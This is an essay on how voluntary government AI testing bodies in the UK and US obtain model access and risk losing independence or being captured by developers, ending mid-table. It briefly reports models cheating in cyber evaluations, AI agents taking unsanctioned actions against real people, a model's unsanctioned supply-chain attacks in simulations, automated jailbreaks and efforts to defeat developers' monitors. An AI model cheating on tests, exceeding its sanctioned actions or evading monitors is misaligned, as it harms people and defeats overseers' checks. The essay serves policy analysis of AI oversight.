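# Independence and voluntary access in government testing of AI models

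## What are voluntary AI testing bodies, and what do they need from developers?

A voluntary AI testing body is an organisation, usually a government institute, that examines AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards but has no legal power to make developers hand them over. These bodies test "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which are built by a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Testing is most useful before a model's release, while the developer can still fix it or hold it back. Permission to test at that stage is called pre-deployment access, and only the developer can give it.

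The discussion centres on two bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a US centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. The US centre has had three names in three years and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### The UK institute

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 and gave an initial £100 million. Leading AI companies pledged "priority access" to their systems that year. In November 2023 the government made the Taskforce permanent under the AISI name. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), says the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity"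 from sudden advances in AI.

According to the paper, the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not designate any system as "safe", and the paper's definition of an evaluation rules out a pass/fail test. DSIT acknowledged that the work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems" and said the government would seek the same access that companies had promised the Taskforce, a request with no statutory backing.

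In early 2025 the department replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and added a team on criminal misuse. The change was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. How much the institute's work changed is disputed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, describes the rebranding as a real narrowing that removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope. The founding paper did list bias and discrimination among its priorities, while AISI now lists research areas such as cyber misuse, safeguards, control and human influence.

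The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which makes it part of a ministry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and that only legislation could change this. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament when a company declines to provide a model before release. AISI reports having £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority use of over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources.

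### The US centre

In 2023 the Biden administration negotiated with AI companies for voluntary access to their newest models before deployment, chiefly to test for national security risks, and then created the US AI Safety Institute to run the tests. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025, described its origins in a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). Congress never authorised or funded the institute. Its money came from what Reich called "couch change" in the Commerce Department's budget, and Stanford lent Reich to it at no cost to the government.

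In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations". Lutnick had already told an awards ceremony that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The present name followed a September 2026 executive order directing all federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

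The wording of the mandate barely changed with the second renaming. NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre will be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. It is to establish "voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A body that has to ask for access needs a point of contact for industry, so that role is weaker evidence of closeness to industry than it may seem. The duty to resist foreign regulation is harder to reconcile with neutral testing, because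 it makes the centre an advocate for some of the companies whose models it tests.

CAISI is also small and exposed to political pressure. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials about six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

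### What a test consists of

A government test combines several methods, from quick and shallow to slow and deep. AISI described three of them in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. Automated benchmarks ask a model hundreds of questions to assess its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a given threat work through scenarios with the model and try to break its safeguards. Human uplift studies resemble randomised controlled trials. Novices or computer science students attempt parts of a harmful task, some with the model's help, and researchers measure how much the help improved their results. Red-teamers use the benchmark results to decide where to look, as AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* explains.

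These methods answer different questions. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a Google-supported study for the defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes what a model can do (whether it could help to make a weapon, for example) from what it tends to do when left to itself, such as deceiving its users. Whether the safeguards hold against someone determined to get round them is a further question. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

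### What each kind of access reveals

What testers can learn about a model depends on the access its developer gives them. Researchers usually classify this access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access covers the whole system, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). The paper adds a fourth category, "outside-the-box" access, for documents and other background information.

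Papers use the labels "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" differently, so it is safer to name the specific kind of access. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which means training a model further on data of the tester's choice, as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. They also put the model's raw reasoning traces under black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues, who borrow their scheme, move the traces up a level.

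| What the tester gets | What it can find out | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What a customer can get the model to do with its safeguards on | Open to any customer after release; only the developer before |
| Safeguards-removed version | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Developer |
| Raw reasoning traces | Whether a low score reflects inability or a refusal | Developer, for most closed models |
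| Output probabilities, fine-tuning | How likely rare answers are; what further training brings out | Developer, though some sell a restricted form |
| Weights and internal activity | Hidden behaviour that the tester's prompts did not trigger | Developer, unless it publishes the weights |
| Internal documents | What went into training, what the company's own tests found, how the safeguards work | Developer |
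| Staff time | How the company makes safety decisions; whether an odd result comes from a faulty set-up | Developer |
| Days before release | Whether problems turn up while the developer can still act on them | Developer |

Testers need a version of the model with its safeguards removed, which developers often call "helpful-only". When a public model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. This matters because users regularly find ways round refusals. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer that reports only results with the safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once users bypass them.

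Output probabilities, which a model assigns to its possible next words, help testers study rare behaviour because they can be used to estimate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Across a hundred million uses by the public, that answer would appear about 10,000 times. But a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905), and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Limits on how fast customers can query the public interface make it harder to run that many attempts.

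A tester with access to the weights can also alter the model's internal activity and watch for behaviour that ordinary prompting missed. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This partly addresses developers' worry about theft. The worry is reasonable, because even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design.

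Developers' documents and staff time are easy to underrate. For one evaluation, OpenAI attested to METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was a modest disclosure, but METR could not have obtained it by querying the model. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI credits "non-public tooling and safeguard details" from Anthropic and OpenAI with improving its evaluations.

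Testers also need enough time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They consider three weeks or less usually too short to design new tests or repeat failed ones, so a tester with that little time mostly finds the obvious problems. During a longer window, though, the developer may keep changing the model, and the version tested may not be the one released to the public.

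### Testers, regulators and private evaluators

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. AISI and CAISI similarly test AI models, but they cannot set binding standards. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 study, argues that an institute is better placed to work with companies if it leaves regulation to other agencies. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them.

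Private evaluators are in some ways more similar to the government institutes, since they also depend on developers' permission. METR focuses on how well models carry out long tasks by themselves, and Apollo Research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. They typically work with a company when it opts in, or when it commissions and pays for the work, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). A government institute has public funding, so it does not need the developer's fee. It also has access to national security information that developers lack, as Marta Granados Hernández points out in a commentary for the think tank CEPA. However, Granados Hernández notes that the UK institute cannot impose decisions on companies, and neither can METR.

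### Independence, goodwill, leverage and capture

A tester is independent when it can choose what it tests, reach its own conclusions and publish them without the developer's consent. Private contracts for access are a weak foundation for this independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) finds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. It also says auditors should be free of political influence. CAISSI's ties to the White House put in doubt whether it meets this separate requirement, whatever its relations with industry.

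Goodwill is a developer's willingness to cooperate when no law requires it, even if its motive is self-interest. Reich thought that the voluntary framework served the companies' own interests, because outside tests let them say that they were not assessing themselves and might offer some protection if a disaster led to lawsuits. Leverage is anything that makes a developer worse off for refusing or obstructing a test. Legal compulsion is the plainest form, but a large customer who will not buy an untested model also has leverage.

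Capture happens when a public body drifts towards serving the interests of the firms it examines. It does not require bribery or even intent. An official who softens their wording to keep a working relationship pleasant may sincerely believe that the relationship protects the public.

Two contrasting claims about voluntary testing follow from this dependence. One is that a tester that acts as an adversary, by choosing awkward tests and publishing what developers would rather keep quiet, will lose the access it needs. The other is that a tester with no leverage over developers will keep its access only by becoming captive to their interests.

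## Why might an independent tester lose its access?

A developer that gives a government institute access to an unreleased model takes a risk that no law requires, and it can refuse the next request if it regrets the decision. The goodwill argument is therefore that a tester that relies on voluntary access will see more by working with developers than by confronting them, because a developer that expects a hostile tester will withhold its model.

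Supporters can make this case on safety grounds alone. Suppose a friendly tester gets three weeks with a version of a model without safeguards and finds eight of its ten serious flaws. The developer fixes all eight before release, and the tester publishes two of them. A hostile tester would have published all eight, so the developer refuses it access. It tests the public interface after release and publishes the three flaws it finds. The public learns slightly more from the hostile tester, but the model is released with ten serious flaws instead of two. This assumes that the developer fixes flaws reported in private. If it fixes only the two that the tester will publish, most of the advantage disappears.

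### What developers fear

Pre-deployment testing takes time when a product is nearly ready to sell. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body to which companies would submit frontier models up to thirty days before release. A company could run its own final checks during that time, but a serious finding in the fourth week would force it to either miss its launch date or release a model that an official body has told it is dangerous.

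A developer may also withdraw access because it worries about leaks or accidents. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that a body with early access to every leading company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. It later described the security changes it had made and acknowledged that more work remained. A developer that supplies a model with its safeguards removed has good reason to ask how well the tester can contain it.

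Publicity may also lead a developer to withdraw a tester's access. Brundage and colleagues observe that public reports of safety incidents can provoke a media backlash, which gives developers a reason to obscure safety information. Companies that cooperate are more exposed to this backlash, because testing may put their models' flaws in the news, while a rival that refused has no test results to report.

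Independent testing could either increase or reduce a company's legal risk. A published finding could help a plaintiff show that the company knew about a danger before release. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that third-party verification could reduce companies' exposure to liability by letting them show that they had followed best practice. The effect would presumably depend largely on whether the company had fixed the problem.

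A developer with these worries can easily stop granting access. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. A company can therefore punish a tester without breaking a contract, by declining to sign the next one. Independent researchers who probe models also risk losing their access or receiving legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

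A developer can also limit access less conspicuously than by refusing it outright, by offering fewer days or a model with its safeguards still on. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on giving outside evaluators deep access to developers' systems and staff, recommends clear access rights partly because developers might otherwise restrict access during a review. Such rights would also help developers by letting them specify the precautions they need against security, legal and intellectual property risks.

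### Who makes the argument

The AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its cooperative approach most plainly on 12 October 2026, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The paper describes the practices and controls that AISI thinks frontier developers most urgently need, now that AI progress has outpaced several existing ones. AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and instead offers to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort on best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards.

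How much this reveals is debatable, because AISI has no power to mandate anything and the sentence partly describes its legal position. But AISI could have listed the practices without adding the reassurance. Adding it makes most sense if AISI believes that developers would otherwise worry about its intentions, and that their worry would make its work harder.

AISI reassured developers, but the minister for AI sounded tougher on the same day. Narayan (2026) announced AISI's paper on standards in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, and promised in the same speech that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

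The British government has even presented legislation as a way to support cooperation. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records the government's plan to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers, and its promise to consult shortly on binding regulations for companies building the most powerful models. By November 2026 the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, as MPs noted in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

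Those MPs accept part of the goodwill argument. They say voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made AISI's "invaluable work" possible, and they want the government to protect both. But they say cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety. They list the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

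The committee also observes that most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. This seems to help the goodwill argument, perhaps more than the MPs intended, because even if Parliament passed a law, AISI might still depend on foreign companies' willingness to cooperate, at least for models they had not yet offered to British customers.

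Nguyen and colleagues draw a different conclusion from much the same facts. They treat independence as one unresolved question for a US oversight body, and access and talent as another. They argue that an independent body without guaranteed access is "free to evaluate only what it is allowed to see". Expertise has also moved into private companies, so testers need the industry's people as well as its models. Their solution is multi-year agreements rather than a gentler tester. These agreements would tie companies' funding to model access, including access to systems used only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one.

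### The participation condition

A simple inequality, the participation condition, shows how these considerations fit together. It says when a developer gains more from cooperating than from refusing. It uses five quantities:

- B is the benefit of taking part.
- C is the fixed cost, such as staff time, delay and the risk of a leak, which the developer bears whatever the tests show.
- q is the chance that the tester publishes an adverse finding.
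- H is the harm that such a publication does to the developer.
- R is the cost of refusing, for example in lost sales or political trouble.

A developer that takes part can expect B − C − qH. One that refuses gets −R. It therefore takes part if

B − C − qH ≥ −R.

Adding R and qH to both sides gives B + R − C ≥ qH, and dividing by H gives the highest value of q that the developer will accept:

q ≤ (B + R − C) / H.

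Suppose that B = 6, C = 2 and H = 20, in any unit, and that the developer loses nothing by refusing (R = 0). The ceiling on q is then (6 − 2)/20 = 0.2, so the developer will accept up to a one-in-five chance of an adverse publication. If the loss from refusing equals the benefit of taking part (R = B = 6), the ceiling rises to (6 + 6 − 2)/20 = 0.5. If R stays at zero but the harm from publication halves to 10, the ceiling is 4/10 = 0.4.

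The ceiling matters because q depends on the model as well as the tester. Suppose two developers both have a ceiling of 0.2. The first has a careful safety team and expects a 10% chance that testers will find something serious, while the second expects a 40% chance. A tester that publishes every serious finding will keep its access to the first developer's model and lose access to the second's. To keep both, it would have to leave half of the second developer's bad results unpublished, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. This is a problem for supporters of independence, because the tester first loses access to the model that most needs testing. Supporters of goodwill have a similar problem, because their tester keeps its access by withholding findings about the riskier company. With R = 6, both developers would stay even if the tester published everything.

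Nobody has measured the real values, but there is some evidence about B. *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025) reports AISI's director as saying that developers share unreleased models because they want insight into any dangers in them. AISI's specialists in attacking AI systems also work with model providers to find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards, which saves the companies some work.

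Reich, the former US institute official, thought the companies had been easy to persuade because the voluntary framework suited them, though he had no direct insight into the original negotiations. At the time of his talk in March 2025, he knew of no company that had left. Easy agreement might mean that companies valued the tests highly, or that they expected q to be very low.

R was probably small for most of this period, at least in Britain. No one there has to tell Parliament when a company declines a test, and a refusal that nobody hears about does the developer very little harm.

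A tester can satisfy the condition by publishing less, which lowers q but makes the tester less independent. Otherwise, one of the other terms has to change, or the tester has to find work that needs no permission. The main proposals for protecting voluntary testers take one of these last two approaches.

| Safeguard | Effect | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | Raises B | Approval is worth more from a tester that has failed other models |
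| Tests of released models | Avoids the condition | The tester can query the model as any customer can |
| Legal protection for shared information | Lowers H | Plaintiffs and rivals cannot exploit what a developer discloses |
| Several testers | Raises R | Refusing one tester looks worse when others have access |
| Better agreement terms | Lowers H | The developer has time to fix a flaw before the tester publishes it |
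| Outside leverage | Raises R | Customers or governments penalise a refusal |

Some of these could backfire. Legal protection that also stopped the tester from publishing would lower q as well as H. A developer with several testers to choose from might refuse the strict ones without losing anything.

### Do developers punish candour?

In the goodwill argument, B stays fixed while q rises. This may be the argument's weakest assumption, because a developer gets both private advice about flaws and credibility from a test. The advice is just as useful if the tester publishes nothing, but an independent tester can offer more credibility. Nguyen and colleagues contrast a "badge of quality" that American models could carry into every market with an "industry stamp" that few people would have any incentive to honour.

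If a reputation for publishing bad results raised B from 6 to 10, the ceiling in the example would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, the same rise as when H fell by half. But the extra credibility is worth most to a developer that expects to do well, so it would do little to persuade the company with a 40% chance of a serious finding, the one the tester was in danger of losing.

AISI's publications offer a partial test of whether unwelcome findings lead developers to withdraw access. In February 2026 it published an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks, attacks that get round a model's safeguards on many different requests, and said it worked against the best-defended systems. Developers did not cut off its access. In May it announced a partnership with Microsoft, and in July it reported on its attempts to defeat the internal monitors that frontier companies use on their AI systems. That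 month it also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In late September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models.

This record counts against the strongest version of the claim, that any embarrassing publication ends the relationship. It is weaker evidence that developers tolerate candour in general. A list of publications leaves out any findings that AISI softened or withheld, and any models it never received. The July result on cheating also covered so many tests that it may not have embarrassed any one company more than its rivals. The finding about GPT-6 Astra named a single company's model, so it is a better test of OpenAI's tolerance, but it came too late in the year to show much about the long run.

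In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent private evaluators in their companies, with "employee-like" privileges and access to models before deployment. This pressure had raised R in the inequality. Yet *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. Developers may be more willing to let outsiders examine a model than to let them report what they find. If so, a tester could keep its access however adversarial its methods were, as long as it accommodated developers on publication.

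### What the inequality leaves out

The condition describes a single decision about a single model, but testers and developers deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that a tester expects ten more models from a company and thinks that publishing a harsh report carries a 20% risk of losing them all. Publishing would then lose the tester two future tests on average. An official who cares only about public safety might reasonably hold the report back, and might reason the same way next time, even if no one at the company has made a threat. Brundage and colleagues describe this as "implicit pressure" on assessors to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardise continued access.

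Repeated testing can also help the tester. A developer cannot know in advance whether a new tester will be fair, but after several releases it can see whether the tester checked its facts and gave warning before publishing. If the tester did, the developer could expect less harm from an adverse finding, even if the tester remains just as frank.

The inequality also leaves out staff sympathies. It treats q as a policy that the tester chooses, but q also depends on many small judgements by people who may have friends at the company or hope to work there. AISI's technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their knowledge improves the tests, which raises B, and some people who leave AI companies become those companies' sharpest critics. Still, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they grow close to a developer's staff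 or depend on the developer for future work. The paper suggests cooling-off periods to reduce the influence of a possible future job.

Finally, the condition includes only a tester and a developer, but other governments can intervene. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading US companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute got its access back after 17 days, and they conclude that the goodwill it relies on is "no longer certain". Such a request gives a company a reason not to cooperate, whatever it thinks of the tester. It also weakens the case for holding back criticism, because if the White House was concerned about who saw the models first, gentler reports from AISI would not have protected its access.

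## When does cooperation without leverage become capture?

The opposing argument also starts from the fact that a developer can refuse the next request for access. A tester that knows this will try to predict what the developer would object to and avoid it. Its work may gradually come to suit the firms it examines, even if none of them ever threatens it.

### How a tester censors itself

Self-censorship can begin with the choice of questions. Suppose a tester has two weeks with a new model. It could measure the model's hacking skills, which the developer also measures and expects to discuss, or it could investigate whether the developer would notice if the model sabotaged the developer's research. The sabotage question is more likely to embarrass the developer, and the tester would need more of the developer's help to answer it. With so little time, the tester can easily justify choosing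 the hacking tests.

The tester then has to describe what it found, and it might soften "the model helped novices complete most steps of a dangerous procedure" to "the model showed increased capability on some tasks". Both sentences may be accurate, and the milder one is easier to defend if only a few novices took part. The tester must also decide whom to tell. A private report to the company's safety team may get a flaw fixed as quickly as a public one, and it doesn't reduce the company's goodwill toward the tester.

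Each of these decisions is reasonable, but their effects multiply. For example, a tester with guaranteed access might find 100 serious problems and describe them all plainly in public. A dependent tester might never look for 20 of those, describe 16 of the remaining 80 so mildly that readers miss them, and tell only the developer about 13 of the last 64. The public would then clearly learn of 51, although each decision removed only about a fifth of the problems that were left. A supporter of the goodwill argument could fairly reply that the developer may still fix the problems it heard about in private, but it cannot fix the 20 that nobody looked for.

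Testers as a group can also drift towards developers' interests even if no individual tester softens its reports. Suppose five testers have access and developers stop working with the two most candid. The remaining three will be more accommodating on average than the original five, though each could truthfully say it had never changed a report under pressure.

### Why outsiders struggle to see it

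Self-censorship is harder to detect than bribery, which requires a deal between two people and tends to leave traces such as payments or promised jobs. An official who self-censors can skip a test without involving anyone else, and a test that nobody ran leaves no record.

Open conflicts of interest are easier to challenge. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, the chair of the public research funder ARIA. Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made of it. She did not accuse Clifford of misconduct in the letter, and ARIA does not test models for the government. She could ask about the conflict only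 because the appointment was known.

### Ayres and Braithwaite's game

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Tripartism* (1991) and in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that the conditions that help a regulator and a firm cooperate also help the firm capture the regulator. They were writing about business regulation in general.

Their evidence included an earlier study of 96 Australian agencies, which Braithwaite had co-written. Agencies were more likely to cooperate with companies, and less likely to prosecute them, if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back repeatedly and recruited many inspectors from that industry. People who expect to meet again have good reason to treat each other well, but they also have time to become friends or to find out whether the other can be corrupted. AISI is in a similar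 position because it deals repeatedly with a few companies in one industry, and its senior technical staff include some of those companies' former employees.

The usual protections against capture are rotating inspectors, narrowing their discretion and making one agency responsible for several industries. *Tripartism* points out that these also make cooperation harder. Rotation, for example, makes favours less likely, but a new inspector who knows nobody at the company is also less likely to know where to look for problems.

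Ayres and Braithwaite built their analysis on a game by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a regulator wants a factory to remove sulphur from its emissions. The factory can comply in good faith or evade the rules, and the regulator can be flexible or insist on every detail.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
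| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

In a single encounter, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. If both follow these incentives, they end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, which is worse for both than the 100 tons and $2 million they would get by cooperating. If they meet repeatedly, the regulator can play tit-for-tat, starting out flexible, becoming strict when the firm evades, and returning to flexibility once the firm complies.

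Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture as a change in what the regulator cares about. Let α be the weight the regulator gives to the firm's interests, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). To put both sides on one scale, suppose saving the firm $1 million is worth as much as removing 25 tons of sulphur. Each side then values the four outcomes at 125, 100, 75 and 50, from its best to its worst.

If the firm evades and the regulator stays flexible, the regulator's own score is 50 and the firm's is 125. A regulator with weight α values this outcome at

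50(1 − α) + 125α = 50 + 75α.

If the regulator becomes strict instead, both sides score 75. The regulator will therefore stop punishing evasion when 50 + 75α > 75, that is, when α > 1/3. In this example, a regulator could care almost twice as much about the public as about the firm and still let the firm cheat.

But some sympathy for the firm is useful. If the firm is complying in good faith, a strict regulator scores 125 and the firm 50, which the regulator values at 125 − 75α. Once α exceeds 1/3, that is less than the 100 the regulator gets by staying flexible, so it stops making needless demands. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture" and think it benefits society. A tester shows this useful sympathy when it gives a developer time to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the harmful kind when it leaves the flaw out altogether. With these numbers, both kinds begin at the same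 value of α. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted regulators to have a professional culture that disapproved of needless harshness and of letting cheats off.

### The two remedies

Ayres and Braithwaite's first remedy, which they call tripartism, is to bring an outside group into the regulator's dealings with the firm. The group would see everything the regulator sees, join the negotiations, and have the power to take the firm to court itself. In workplace safety, for example, a union representative would accompany the inspector and could bring a case if the inspector wrongly declined to. A firm that wanted a favour would then have to win over the union as well as the inspector.

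Firms could capture the outside group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place. They also worried about zealots who would attack even cooperative firms. They thought exclusion caused much of this zealotry. In their model, a group that cannot tell whether a firm is cooperating does best to attack it every time. They described their case for tripartism as "purely theoretical".

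People would probably disagree about which group to choose for AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some private evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk.

The other remedy is to hold severe sanctions in reserve. Ayres and Braithwaite describe an "enforcement pyramid" that starts with persuasion and rises through warning letters, fines, criminal prosecution and temporary closure to loss of the firm's licence. They expected regulators with the harshest penalties to use persuasion most, since firms would know what could follow. Some Australian agencies fitted this description. The broadcasting tribunal, for instance, could shut a station down but hardly ever did. The data did not show whether such agencies achieved more than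 others.

The intermediate steps matter because a regulator whose only penalty is drastic cannot credibly threaten to use it for an ordinary offence. American AI policy in 2026 had this gap. The US government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). So a government may use a drastic measure, but it is unlikely to do so against a developer that gives its testers four days with a model instead of fourteen. In September the White House chose a much gentler approach. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) reported that six companies had signed a plan based on independent audits and internal controls, and that the country would keep to self-regulation.

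A voluntary tester has no such sanctions, and the developer, unlike the firm in the sulphur game, does not have to keep playing. A stricter regulator raises the firm's costs, but if a voluntary tester becomes strict, the developer can end the relationship, and the tester may lose more from this than the developer does. Tit-for-tat therefore works poorly for the tester, because retaliating may end the game. The tester can still publish what it already knows, which may hurt the developer, but it can do this only once if the developer then refuses it the next model.

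Tripartism would be easier to imitate without new laws. AISI could ask an independent panel to review its test plans and unpublished reports. But developers would have to agree to let the panel see confidential material, and the panel could not sue them.

### What experts say about industry influence

Most evidence of industry influence on AI policy is private, so researchers have relied largely on interviews. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

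Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. One described companies hosting workshops that framed which harms from AI were important. Experts in nine interviews named information management, or selectively withholding and releasing information. One example was OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

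A voluntary tester is exposed to both kinds of influence. It relies on developers for much of what it knows about an unreleased model, and that knowledge affects what it decides to test. But government testing can also reduce companies' influence. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies liked to argue over technical details because they knew far more than policymakers did. A government with its own testers is better able to dispute companies' technical claims.

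These numbers are counts of the interviews that raised each kind of influence as important, not measures of how often companies use it or how well it works. The researchers showed interviewees a list of mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers, and asked about AI policy in general, not about testing institutes. They left private threats out of their discussion because they considered them less relevant to the United States. The study is therefore better at identifying ways a tester might be influenced than at showing that any tester was.

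Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way that an earlier scholar had argued financial regulators identified with banks. In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was more worried. In its report on large language models, it warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL.

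### The American centre's two roles

CAISI tests models and is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government, so it has more to lose from a harsh report than if it only did testing. Being the point of contact is not in itself evidence of capture. But a company that resents a report could withdraw from joint research and other agreements as well as from testing, and the centre would then be failing at both jobs. Separate teams for testing and industry relations would help somewhat, though the same director would still answer for both.

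The White House has reportedly asked the centre's staff to brief it informally, which raises a different problem. Political control could make the centre gentler or harsher towards developers, depending on what the White House wanted from them at the time. The centre's position is a good reason to check its work for signs of capture, but it is not evidence that the centre has ever changed a finding to please a company.

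### When dependence changes the conclusions

Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that a tester can depend on a company for access without being captured by it. Journalists depend on sources who could stop talking to them, and still publish stories those sources dislike. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture supports this reply, because it requires industry influence to have produced a result that harms the public interest. A tester is not captured if guaranteed access would not have changed its questions or its report.

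AISI's defenders can also point to the dozens of vulnerabilities that Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying through pre-deployment tests. This is good evidence that the tests are useful, but it is little evidence of whether AISI has been captured, since developers are usually glad to learn of flaws in private. AISI's critical publications, such as its finding about GPT-6 Astra, are more relevant to that question.

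The reply seems right to me as a matter of definition, but it leaves outsiders with a practical problem.

 They cannot read the report that a tester with guaranteed access would have written, so they have to look for indirect signs.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
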